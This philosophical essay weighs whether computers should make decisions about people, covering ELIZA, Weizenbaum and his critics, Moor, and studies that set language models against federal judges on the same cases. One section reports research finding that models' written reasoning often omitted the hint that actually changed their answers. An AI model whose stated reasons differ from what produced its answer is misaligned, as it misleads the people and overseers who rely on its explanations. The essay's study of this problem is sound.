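# What machines can decide and what they should decide

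## The distinction and where it comes from

Courts, employers, hospitals and government agencies use computer programs to help make decisions about individual people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or early release from prison. For some of these decisions, a program is faster or more accurate than a trained person. Whether that is reason enough to let the program decide is a question in moral and political philosophy, and computer scientists and philosophers have argued about it since at least the 1970s.

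According to the better decision argument, people have a claim to the best available decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Opponents reply that people also have an interest in how the decision is made, in their relationship with whoever makes it, and in being able to hold someone accountable afterwards. On their view, a machine's speed or accuracy does not by itself justify letting it decide.

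Even if the opponents are right that accuracy is not enough, it does not follow that a human has to decide, since a machine's decision might come with a fair procedure and a person responsible for it. The claim that a human must decide needs a separate argument.

### The inference and its missing premise

The reasoning under dispute usually has this form:

1. Some measure shows how good decisions of a certain kind are, for instance the share of diagnoses that prove correct.
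2. A machine scores better on that measure than the people who now make the decisions.
3. Therefore an institution should adopt the machine and let it decide.

Good evidence can establish that the machine scores better, but the claim that an institution should adopt it is about what somebody ought to do. That claim follows from the finding if nothing outside the measure matters to who or what should decide, but people who argue this way seldom state that premise. Without it, a person can accept every figure in the comparison and still refuse the machine without contradiction.

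A weaker premise would also do, namely that other things may matter but, in a given case, matter less than the gain in accuracy. If a program catches many cancers that radiologists miss, few patients will care much about who read the scan. This premise is probably true quite often, but its defenders have to argue for it case by case, which requires some idea of what the other things are.

Some of them are results that the measure leaves out. A hospital may count correct diagnoses but not the patients who stop coming. Others may not be results at all. Philosophers describe this as the difference between a procedure's instrumental value, which it has because it leads to better results, and its non-instrumental value, which is whatever value it has apart from its results, for example as a form of respect for the person concerned.

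A restaurant manager has to decide which employees will work on New Year's Eve. She asks all of them about their plans, draws up the roster, tells a disappointed waiter why he is on it, and listens to his complaint. Asking has instrumental value because she learns that the cook's mother is in the hospital and can make a better roster. But if a scheduling program with access to everyone's calendar would have produced the same roster, asking added nothing to the result. If the waiter could still fairly complain that nobody asked him, asking must also have non-instrumental value. It is unclear how much that value matters for one evening's work, but most people would say it matters more for a prison sentence.

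The manager in this example fills three roles. She makes the decision, explains it by giving the waiter her reasons, and answers for it, which means taking the criticism and, if the roster turns out to be unfair, bearing the consequences. The waiter is the decision-subject, the person whom the decision is about and who lives with its effects. In a small restaurant one person fills all three roles, so nobody needs separate words for them. With the scheduling program, the roles are separated. The program makes the roster, an assistant reads reasons off a screen, and either the owner answers for the roster or nobody does.

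Explaining a decision, in this sense, means giving the reasons that justify it. Telling the waiter "The software ranked you ninth" gives the cause of the decision but leaves open whether there was any good reason for it. Answerability is a standing that a person has when others can ask her to justify a particular decision and she takes responsibility for it. A printout may contain excellent reasons for a decision even if no one has that standing.

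### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the problem through ELIZA, a program he wrote that many people now call the first chatbot. He was born in Berlin in 1923 to a Jewish family that fled Nazi Germany when he was 13. Before MIT, he worked at General Electric on a system that automated the handling of bank checks, as Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation*. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine prints, and did not intend to invent a chatbot.

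Users of ELIZA (Weizenbaum, 1966) typed a sentence on an electric typewriter connected to a mainframe computer, and the computer typed its response on the same typewriter. The program scanned the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. Each keyword had a set of decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a sentence into parts, and each decomposition rule had a set of reassembly rules for building a response from those parts.

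His own example was the sentence "It seems that you hate me." One decomposition rule for the keyword "you" is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. The rule cuts the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where the 3 stands for the third part. The program therefore printed "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure doesn't depend on what "hate" means, so it would have handled "It seems that you tickle me" the same way.

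Other devices made the output less mechanical. Keywords had ranks, so in the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me" the word "everybody" could take precedence over "I" and produce a question about whom in particular the user had in mind. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by then held only about 50 keywords. The program also swapped pronouns and discarded everything except a single phrase. In the conversation he published, the user typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." Under the program's rules, "Well" is dropped because it comes before a comma and no keyword has appeared yet, "my" becomes "your", and "me" becomes "you". The program printed "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". When it found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Near the end the user typed only "Bullies", and ELIZA printed a question about whether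 that had anything to do with the boyfriend.

The rules were in a script that a writer could change without changing the program. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, and so supplies both that purpose and the knowledge and insight the psychiatrist seems to have.

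Weizenbaum opened his paper by writing that a program's magic "crumbles away" once someone explains its workings, and he hoped readers would come to see ELIZA as a curiosity. But in a passage that Berry quotes, he wrote that he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that some wanted to be alone with it. Weizenbaum wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

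What shocked him more was the response of some psychiatrists. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who wrote conversation programs himself, seriously proposed to turn part of the therapist's work over to programs of this type. Weizenbaum had taken it for granted that one person can help another with emotional problems only by sharing in the experience of them and coming to understand them through empathy. He had not imagined that a practicing psychiatrist would want to replace that with technique. (Commentators still bring up ELIZA when someone praises a present-day chatbot as a therapist, as one sees in The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*.)

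ELIZA shows only that a person's feeling of being understood is poor evidence that anything has understood them. If a clinic had used that feeling to measure good therapy, ELIZA might have scored respectably, which is a reason to examine measures carefully. We can't infer from ELIZA what a far better program could do, or whether anyone should use it.

### Weizenbaum's argument

Ten years later Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. He used "calculation" to mean reaching a result by applying logic to what one has been given. He wrote that a computer does this, and that "judgment" is the wrong word for its output, which is "a determined calculation" with only one possible outcome. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) treats this passage as central to Weizenbaum's book. But people can calculate too, and Weizenbaum quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt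 on policy makers who prided themselves on being rational and who "did not judge; they calculated". He was therefore criticizing a way of thinking that computers embody and strengthen, and his distinction between judgment and calculation does not correspond neatly to the one between humans and machines.

He drew a related distinction between deciding and choosing. He wrote that instrumental reason, which finds the means to a given end, can make decisions, "but there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". In the same passage, he argued that science promised people power but brought them servitude and impotence, because power is nothing without the power to choose. A natural reading is that deciding means reaching an outcome once the aims are set, while choosing includes adopting the aims and standing behind them. For example, the scheduling program decides who works on New Year's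 Eve, but somebody chose whether low wage costs should count for more than family obligations.

From this he drew limits on what computer scientists should work on and what computers should do. The commentator Stephen Downes picks out two criteria for rejecting a project. The first is that the very thought of it ought to disgust any civilized person, and Weizenbaum's example was a proposal to connect an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. The second is that it has irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, and his example was automatic speech recognition. Weizenbaum also objected to replacing people with computers in functions that involve "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". Speech recognition is now ordinary, which makes it an awkward example. Almost any important technology has side effects that its inventors cannot foresee, so the second criterion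 on its own would forbid too much.

Weizenbaum's lasting examples were the judge and the psychiatrist. He called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows "that we cannot tell a computer". Computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, he wrote, and may sometimes even arrive at correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He held that they ought not to be given such tasks, and wrote in the same passage that the limits of what computers should do can in the end be stated only as "oughts".

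Weizenbaum's readers have often had trouble telling whether he was relying on a claim about what computers cannot understand or a claim about what they should not be asked to do. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had set no bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He claimed that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must always be alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs. His advice about wisdom also rests on something computers cannot do, though he treated this limit as temporary. He argued that since nobody now has a way of making computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom.

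Other claims do not mention any inability. Machine psychotherapy would be wrong, he told McCarthy, even if it were to "cure" people, because it would spread an image of what it means to be human that would cost human culture too much. He also feared what it would do to the patients. A surgeon has to keep some distance from the body on the table, but the patient must never be led to see himself as a mere object, and Weizenbaum believed that therapy by computer would necessarily lead him there. (He then added that he could not see how such a system could cure anyone in a full enough sense of the word, which brings the "cannot" back in.)

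He had raised another objection in a 1972 article, which Berry also quotes. He argued that when people defer to a computer, "no human is any longer responsible", so there is nothing to agree or disagree with and no basis for a challenge. Philosophers now use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Even a perfectly competent machine could leave the person subject to its decision with nobody to confront.

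### The replies of McCarthy and Buchanan

John McCarthy, of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, circulated a draft of a hostile review. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy accepted that computers should not do what nobody should do, but saw no other objection to a computer psychotherapist that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy, which cuts the brain's frontal connections, also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and to the surgeon.

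McCarthy (1976) responded two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He would rather say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. This rewording is a good move that also works in other cases. Whenever a critic names a harm that the measure leaves out, a defender of the machine can add it to the measure and compare again, which is a fair reply to an objection about results. McCarthy had in mind the tests of efficacy and side effects that are customary in medicine.

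Broadening "cure" in this way weakens the original inference, however. If the word now covers the patient's personality and view of himself, removing symptoms faster than a therapist does not by itself show that a program is better. McCarthy in effect agreed that something besides symptom removal matters. It is also not clear that a defender can fit everything that matters into the definition of "cure". Whether a person is accountable for the treatment depends on the arrangements around the program, and better results would not make anyone accountable.

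McCarthy also attacked the claim that a computer's understanding must be alien. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind lack much of the experience that others have, yet come to see the world in a surprisingly similar way. The example shows that a mind can do without much sensory input. It is weaker against the claim that understanding people takes a human life, since people who are deaf and blind still have parents, bodies, friends and fears. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg thought this second claim was the one persuasive point in the book. He argued that the knowledge behind compassion and judgment needs the lifelong experience of having been human, "of having shared love" (Lederberg 1976, in *Weizenbaum book*). He took most of the rest of the book for repeated assertions of personal faith.

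Another reader, Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's own AI laboratory, accepted Weizenbaum's objection but thought it was a technical judgment rather than a moral one. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer. Judges and psychiatrists need a good deal of common culture with the people before them, so he thought a computer would be unsuitable for these roles. Someone may one day bridge that gulf, and the objection would then no longer apply.

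Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford who had worked on expert programs for chemistry and medicine, wrote the most useful of the reviews. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, boiled the book down to an informal argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong for us to bring it about that people get treatment as less than whole persons.
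2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience no language can describe.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

Set out like this, the argument derives "ought not" from "cannot", and without the second line its conclusion has no support. Even with every line in place, the argument has a gap, because human judges do not fully understand the people in front of them either. Buchanan saw that proving the computer's limits would not settle whether computers could sometimes replace people, morally and profitably, because that would still depend on what dehumanizes a person. He warned that someone who pushed the argument to an extreme would have to prefer the worst human decision maker to the best program.

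He also doubted the first line. He wrote that it is sometimes better to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. A ballot counter who knew each voter as a whole person would be dangerous, so the principle cannot be a universal rule. The objection is weaker for the judge and the psychiatrist, whose decisions depend on the details of one person's life. Weizenbaum could have limited the principle to such cases, but he would then have needed to explain why some decisions require treating someone as a whole person and others do not.

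Buchanan and McCarthy both complained that Weizenbaum did not adequately explain his moral objections. McCarthy wanted to know what "obscenity" meant and how a graduate student could be sure of not committing it. Buchanan was struck by a passage in which Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain refusing to treat life as an object. He replied that if scientists give no reasons for halting research, the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions about it. Knowing that a colleague has consulted his conscience does not make anyone safer. The criticism is strong, especially because Weizenbaum himself worried in 1972 about verdicts that nobody could question.

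Weizenbaum never wrote a proper answer to Buchanan's review. In a message to Buchanan that September, Weizenbaum (1976) said the review was deep enough that he would want to think about it considerably before responding, and that he would not find the time.

### Dropping "cannot"

The philosopher James Moor took up the question Weizenbaum had left, which was whether there are decisions computers should never make even if they become competent to make them. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, first separated the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, which includes having the authority. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election. Showing that a computer is able to make a decision therefore does not give it the authority to do so.

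Weizenbaum's point about wisdom fails under this supposition, because it rested on the fact that nobody then knew how to build a wise computer. His claim about unacceptable "bases" also has problems. Moor noted that "bases" could mean the computer's internal workings or the justifications it gives. People seldom inspect a human expert's inner workings, and instead infer competence from performance. Where the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, they can judge by the record of right and wrong picks. Where the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays or sentencing, the justifications matter more. Moor thought it at least conceivable that a computer might one day offer outstanding justifications, from detailed precedents to a superb theory of justice. Researchers can now test this by giving language models the same legal problems as judges.

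A defender of Weizenbaum could answer that the right basis is a human life, and that no quality of reasoning replaces it. This would preserve the objection but shift it from the decision to who makes it. The defender would then have to explain why someone who receives a correct and well-reasoned judgment should care who made it. Perhaps a defendant has an interest in facing someone who could, in other circumstances, have been the defendant. Weizenbaum's talk of whole persons points in that direction, but the argument still has to be made.

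The fear about patients' self-image survives because it never depended on the machine doing badly. But it is a prediction about effects, and Weizenbaum offered it as a belief. McCarthy's tests for side effects could check whether patients come to see themselves as objects, but they would be much less useful for detecting a slow change in a whole culture. In the terms of the New Year's roster, this is an objection about instrumental value, because it points to bad results that a count of cures would miss.

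Responsibility also remains a concern, partly because of the critics. Kuipers held that, as long as nobody can say what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, people must leave no doubt that some human being answers for whatever a machine does. Moor observed that nobody can sue a computer, and that people therefore have a continuing duty to ask how its competence has been shown and why it is better to use it. Buchanan wanted managers who understand the basis of a program's decisions and are able and willing to override them, and he asked how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output. These demands are all about explaining decisions and answering for them, and none requires a human to make the decision.

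Moor did not insist that people always be able to override a computer. If computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever passengers took over, he saw a persuasive moral argument for not letting passengers take over. He recommended judging each use of a computer by whether it promotes our goals and values. The only use he would always forbid is letting computers decide what our basic goals and values should be and how to prioritize them.

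Moor rejected most of Weizenbaum's arguments, but this restriction is close to Weizenbaum's line between deciding and choosing. Moor thought it a small restriction, since people rarely change their basic goals. That may be true of a society, but it is less obviously true of a judge, who has to settle how much mercy should count against deterrence for each defendant, and who may be setting priorities among basic values every time she passes sentence.

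## A language model and federal judges apply the same law

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School have twice given language models a case that other researchers had already given to sitting US federal judges. Moor asked his readers to suppose that a computer was competent to make a judge's decisions. These experiments provide some evidence on whether one is, because the models and judges decided the same cases from nearly the same documents.

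### The war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The written arguments focused on one legal issue that was easy to understand. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported or opposed the lower court's decision, and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic. A court could properly consider the precedent, but the defendant's character had no legal bearing on the issue.

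In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would influence the judges more than the defendant's character would. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the decisions against the two defendants differed by 45 percent. The sample was small, with 31 judges spread over four versions of the case. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, then reported that 91 students from elite American law schools did the opposite, following the precedent and paying little attention to the defendant's character.

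Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, put the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, which made its pattern like that of the students. They tried to get decisions more like the judges' by asking the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. Neither worked. According to Posner and Saran, in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, GPT-4o's answers would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. (They had another model, Claude, write that summary and edited it lightly.)

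### The car accident

The other case is about which state's law applies. Suppose two Nebraska residents have a car accident in Kansas, and one of them sues in a third state. The court there has to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, and the choice can be worth a lot of money if only one of those two states caps damages.

Some American states, including Wyoming, settle this with a rule called *lex loci delicti*, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. Others, including South Dakota, use a standard that leaves more to the judge, who must find the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. When both people live in the same state, their home state usually meets that standard.

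Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave a case of this kind to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes each. They varied whether the judge sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, which of the other two states was the scene of the accident and which was the parties' home, and which party was more sympathetic. Judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. Sympathy made no difference this time. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a blog, they added that judges leaned somewhat toward the plaintiff under both approaches. Judges who should have applied the standard tended to pick the law of the place of the accident instead.

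In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5. It reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

"Correct" here means the result that the state's choice-of-law doctrine requires on a straightforward reading, and an "error" is any departure from it. Posner and Saran took this definition from the original study. They warned that a departure may not be real lawlessness, since a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. The 52% figure therefore combines failures to apply a clear rule with answers that a lawyer might defend.

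Since the only possible answers were Kansas and Nebraska, random guessing would have scored about 50%. But the judges were probably not guessing. A judge who always chose the law of the place of the accident would have been right every time in Wyoming and wrong every time in South Dakota, and the judges' answers lean toward this pattern. The task was also narrow, and nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying. GPT-5's training data may have included the original study, which had been public for some years when the model came out.

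### Error or discretion

The simplest reading is that the judges got the law wrong. In the war-crimes appeal, they gave weight to a factor they were legally required to ignore, and in the accident case, many of them missed an answer that two language models found every time.

Posner and Saran lean toward a different reading. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge in Missouri, quotes their first paper as saying that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would turn out badly. Posner and Saran also point out that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and that few people think students are better judges than the professionals. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked an audience in April 2026 whether they would want law students to be judges.

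The comparison with students is weaker than it looks, because an experienced judge may be better than a student at running a trial or assessing a witness but worse at setting aside feelings about a defendant. To show that the departures were wise, one has to examine them directly.

The experiments don't reflect very well on the judges. Sympathy had no effect in the accident case, and many judges who had a flexible standard applied a rigid rule instead, which looks more like habit than mercy. The judges leaned toward plaintiffs and some avoided damage caps, perhaps because they thought this was fairer to injured people. In the war-crimes appeal, the defendant's character influenced the decisions, but Spamann and Klöhn found that the judges never mentioned it in their written reasons. They wrote about the precedent, other legal points and policy. They may have been unaware of the influence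 or thought it improper to admit. Either way, the losing side could not dispute a consideration that nobody had stated.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas argues that departing from a rule need not make decisions arbitrary. There may be good reasons to depart from it in a particular case, and the question is then whether judges reliably notice them. Neither experiment could measure whether they do, because both counted every departure as an error. Posner and Saran concluded that whether the model was a better or a worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is.

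### Looking only at the output

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposed a test in 2019 that was supposed to avoid those disputes. A panel of expert lawyers reads some judgments by a machine and others by human judges. If the machine's judgments persuade the panel at least as well, Volokh would in principle let the machine replace the judges because, he wrote, what matters is "the result, not the process".

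One objection is that a neural network does not follow legal rules. It multiplies large tables of numbers, and nothing in those tables has to correspond to a statute. Tasioulas describes this as the difference between complying with a rule, which means using it as a guide in reaching a decision, and conforming to it, which means only that the decision matches what the rule requires. Volokh thinks conformity is enough, provided that observers who expect opinions to be consistent with the law find that they are.

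His test has a weakness on its own terms because it measures persuasion. An excellent opinion for the wrong side might persuade a panel, just as ELIZA's users mistook well-placed questions for understanding. The accident experiment is better here because the researchers determined the correct answer beforehand. But that is possible only where the law gives a clear answer, and it often doesn't in the cases that most need a good judge.

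Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, reaches a similar position through what he calls outcome-thinking. He says people should look at the benefits judges bring and ask whether machines could deliver them by other means. He uses the term "AI fallacy" for the insistence that a machine must work the way humans do. His most persuasive evidence concerns courts that deliver very little. According to figures Tasioulas takes from Susskind's book, India had a backlog of 30 million cases and Brazil 100 million, and only 46% of the world's people lived under the protection of the law. Someone who has waited ten years for a judge may reasonably prefer a machine that is adequate and available now.

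The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds an argument about consistency. He, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments that ought to agree. A judge may decide differently after her football team loses, some judges are harsher than others overall, and some are harsh toward one type of defendant and lenient toward another. The worst example the three give is the US asylum system, which assigned applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%, so an applicant's future depended heavily on which judge they were assigned.

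Sunstein argues that an algorithm gives the same answer on Monday as on Wednesday. He concedes that it may be wrong every time, but it will at least treat like cases alike. This is a strong argument against the asylum lottery, and appealing to human discretion doesn't rebut it, because no sensible theory of discretion predicts rates ranging from 5% to 88% on randomly assigned cases.

Language models may not deliver this consistency. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test of whether five models would recommend breaking a contract when a better offer comes along and money can fully compensate the other party. On economically identical facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. If two courts used different models, their decisions could vary as widely as those of asylum judges. Gemini Pro's figure also suggests that a single model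 can give both answers to what is in substance the same question. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' interpretations of legal language were unstable and differed from people's.

A government could require every court to use one model with fixed settings. This would remove most of the noise, but any bias in the model would affect every case in the country. Sunstein could answer that a uniform bias is easier to detect and correct than the separate biases of hundreds of judges. That seems right, provided somebody is looking for the bias.

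All of these writers apply the better decision argument to courts. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, also makes accuracy the test of whether robot judges are acceptable. Tasioulas, who first presented his reply as a lecture in 2021, could still say that no machine had passed anything like Volokh's test. Salinas et al. (2026) have since run a test of nearly the same design on a different kind of legal writing. Sixteen law professors compared answers to students' questions about contract law without knowing who or what had written them. They made nearly 3,000 comparisons (Stanford University, 2026) and preferred the AI's answer to another professor's in 75% of them. They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful and 12.06% of the professors'. An answer to a student doesn't bind anyone or settle a dispute of fact, but these results make it unwise to base the case against AI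 judges on the quality of their legal writing.

### Tasioulas's argument about procedure

Tasioulas favors his opponents by leaving aside mercy and democracy, where a machine might look weak, and considering only the rule of law, in a narrow sense taken from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. On this view, laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must act in line with them. GPT-5 did much better than the judges on the last requirement, which Fuller called congruence.

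Tasioulas argues that congruence matters because it respects people's rational autonomy, their ability to step back from their impulses, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the result. People can plan their lives around the law only if officials apply the law they announced. But if the point is to respect people who act on reasons, how an official arrives at a decision may also matter. Tasioulas compares this to choosing a husband or wife, which a person has reason to do herself even if her parents would choose better.

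Tasioulas uses a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor to illustrate what a good procedure adds. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, hurry from one patient to the next and prescribe by trial and error, without explaining anything or listening. The free doctor studies the origin of the disease, talks with the patient and the patient's friends, learns from them, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees, so the free patient takes part in his own cure. Tasioulas thinks the slave doctor's method resembles machine learning from a large store of data.

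Plato's speaker prefers the free doctor partly because the other method makes the patient more hostile, which is an instrumental reason. To isolate what Tasioulas cares about, we have to suppose that both doctors cure the same number of people and that their patients cooperate equally well. Many people would still rather see the free doctor. It is harder to say how many deaths they should accept to have him.

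Tasioulas then names three things that he thinks are missing when a machine judges, namely explanation, answerability and reciprocity.

#### Explanation

His argument about explanation has four steps. At each step he grants what he disputed in the one before.

1. An explanation has to be available. A company may keep its algorithm secret, and even the engineers may not know why the system gives a particular result.
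2. The people affected have to be able to understand it. An account that only specialists in machine learning can follow is little comfort to a litigant.
3. It has to be an explanation that justifies the decision. Researchers found that one program distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. It was usually right, but snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf. Lex Machina, a system that predicts the results of patent cases, uses features such as the names of the judges and law firms. These may predict who will win without giving any reason why that side should win.
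4. The justification has to have produced the decision. If the system decides on one basis and then composes a respectable argument for the result, the litigant has what Tasioulas calls a "fool's gold version" of a legal reason.

Language models have changed the assessment of the first three steps. A current model can write a full judgment in plain language, citing the law and applying it to the facts, and can rewrite it for a reader who did not understand it. Moor thought this sort of thing conceivable in 1979. The model's reasons may be bad in a given case, but they are available, intelligible and of the right kind. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step.

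Volokh asked only that an AI judge give reasons that support its result. He said he had deliberately not asked it to explain why it reached that result. Computer scientists call an explanation faithful if the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its answer, and they have ways to test this.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor believed the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In most cases, then, the reasoning gave a respectable argument for the answer but left out the hint that had changed it. These models date from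 early 2025, and the rates may be quite different in later ones. But in April 2026 Posner still listed this problem among the main obstacles to replacing judges, saying it was not clear that a model's reasons are "the motivations for their actual decisions".

The method is the one Spamann and Klöhn had used on judges. They too changed something that should have made no difference, saw the decisions move, and looked for it in the written reasons, where it did not appear. So the fourth step is a real objection to machines, but human judges fail it as well, at least sometimes. On the war-crimes appeal GPT-4o did better than they did, since changing the precedent changed its decisions and changing the defendant's character did not. This is some evidence that the legal consideration really was at work. It falls short of showing that the model went through the steps it wrote down, and an experiment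 can detect only those influences that somebody thought to vary. (An irrelevant factor that nobody varied would be like the snow.)

A model is easier to test than a judge. A court could run the same case through a model a thousand times, changing the names, the dates or the defendant's manner, and publish which changes affected the decision. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would remember the case. If faithfulness is what matters, this argument might favor machines, although a defendant would still need someone to run the tests for her.

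#### Answerability

Even if all of these problems were solved, and a model decided correctly for exactly the reasons it gave, Tasioulas thinks it would lack the commitments of a human judge. A judge commits herself to following the law and to her decision as the one the law requires. Because these commitments are hers, a litigant can hold her to them. Tasioulas argues that people value this even when they lose and believe the judge was wrong, which helps explain why some want their day in court when their chances are poor. Current machines cannot stand back and decide whether to commit themselves to the law, so they have no commitments for a litigant to appeal to.

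A fluent model can produce the sentence "I take responsibility for this decision", but the litigant still has nobody to blame or discipline. A court can withdraw a model from use, as a manufacturer recalls a car. In Posner and Saran's experiments, GPT-5 made the decision and could explain it, but nobody was accountable for it. This did no harm because no real litigant depended on the result.

Volokh treats the judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to sound decisions, so we could do without them if we could get sound decisions another way. A remark by Posner makes this hard to accept completely. When the arguments on both sides are evenly balanced, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Both results are defensible in such a case, so a machine cannot be more accurate than a person. If Posner's preference is reasonable, it must rest on something other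 than a concern about errors.

Defenders of AI judges reply that people design the system, choose its training data, test it and decide to use it, and can answer for it. Tasioulas calls this point vitally important, but responds that theirs is a different kind of responsibility from a judge's. The designers and the officials who adopt a system answer to everyone it affects, as a group, for having adopted it, while a judge answers to one litigant for one decision. He therefore claims that a kind of responsibility worth having would disappear, not that a machine judge creates a responsibility gap in the strict sense.

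The distinction is sound. Suppose the person who loses the accident case asks why Kansas law applied to her. The official who bought the system can tell her that it makes no errors in tests, which is a good reason to buy it but doesn't explain why Kansas law applied. Another official could read her file, go through the reasons, and either defend the result as their own view or reverse it. That official would then answer for the particular decision, even though a machine had made it first. Tasioulas could object that the official is defending someone else's work, but appeal judges do this whenever they uphold a ruling. His argument therefore supports a right to have a person review one's case and answer for the result more than it supports the claim that a person must make the initial decision.

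A human signature is not enough either. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant alleged that a state judge had handed her entire decision to AI. Federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit without deciding whether the allegation was true, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. The state judge was immune either way, because ruling in a pending case is a normal judicial act. The litigant could still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. If the allegation were true, the state judge would have been officially accountable for a decision she might have been unable to justify.

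#### Reciprocity

In a trial, the parties argue that they followed the law, and the judge must explain her decision in a way that shows she considered their arguments. Tasioulas calls this reciprocity. The citizen used her reason to work out what the law required of her, the judge does the same, and each recognizes that the other can do so. They have this relationship as human beings, and usually also as members of the same political community. The jury extends this reciprocity to people with no legal training.

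A language model can respond to each argument in a brief, often more patiently than a tired judge, but it is not subject to the same law as the defendant, as a judge is. The judge who rules on a car accident also drives, and another judge could one day rule on an accident of her own. This partly explains Weizenbaum's undeveloped idea that a defendant has an interest in facing someone who might have been in the defendant's place.

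This reply seems the weakest of the three in practice. An asylum seeker does not belong to the judge's political community, so they share only the more general bond between human beings. If she is assigned to the judge who admits 5% of applicants, it is hard to believe that mutual recognition is worth more to her than a fair chance of staying. Tasioulas accepts that reciprocity can lose most or all of its value when decisions systematically depart from the law.

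Critics say that he compares real machines with ideal judges, and he agrees that how judges actually behave needs to be investigated. He adds that a human court at least offers the possibility of explanation, answerability and reciprocity, so litigants can hope for them in a way they cannot with a machine. That possibility is a modest benefit to a litigant whose own judge offers none of them. He also says that gains in accuracy and speed may outweigh everything he describes, and that one has to decide this separately for each proposal and each area of law.

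### What courts allow in 2026

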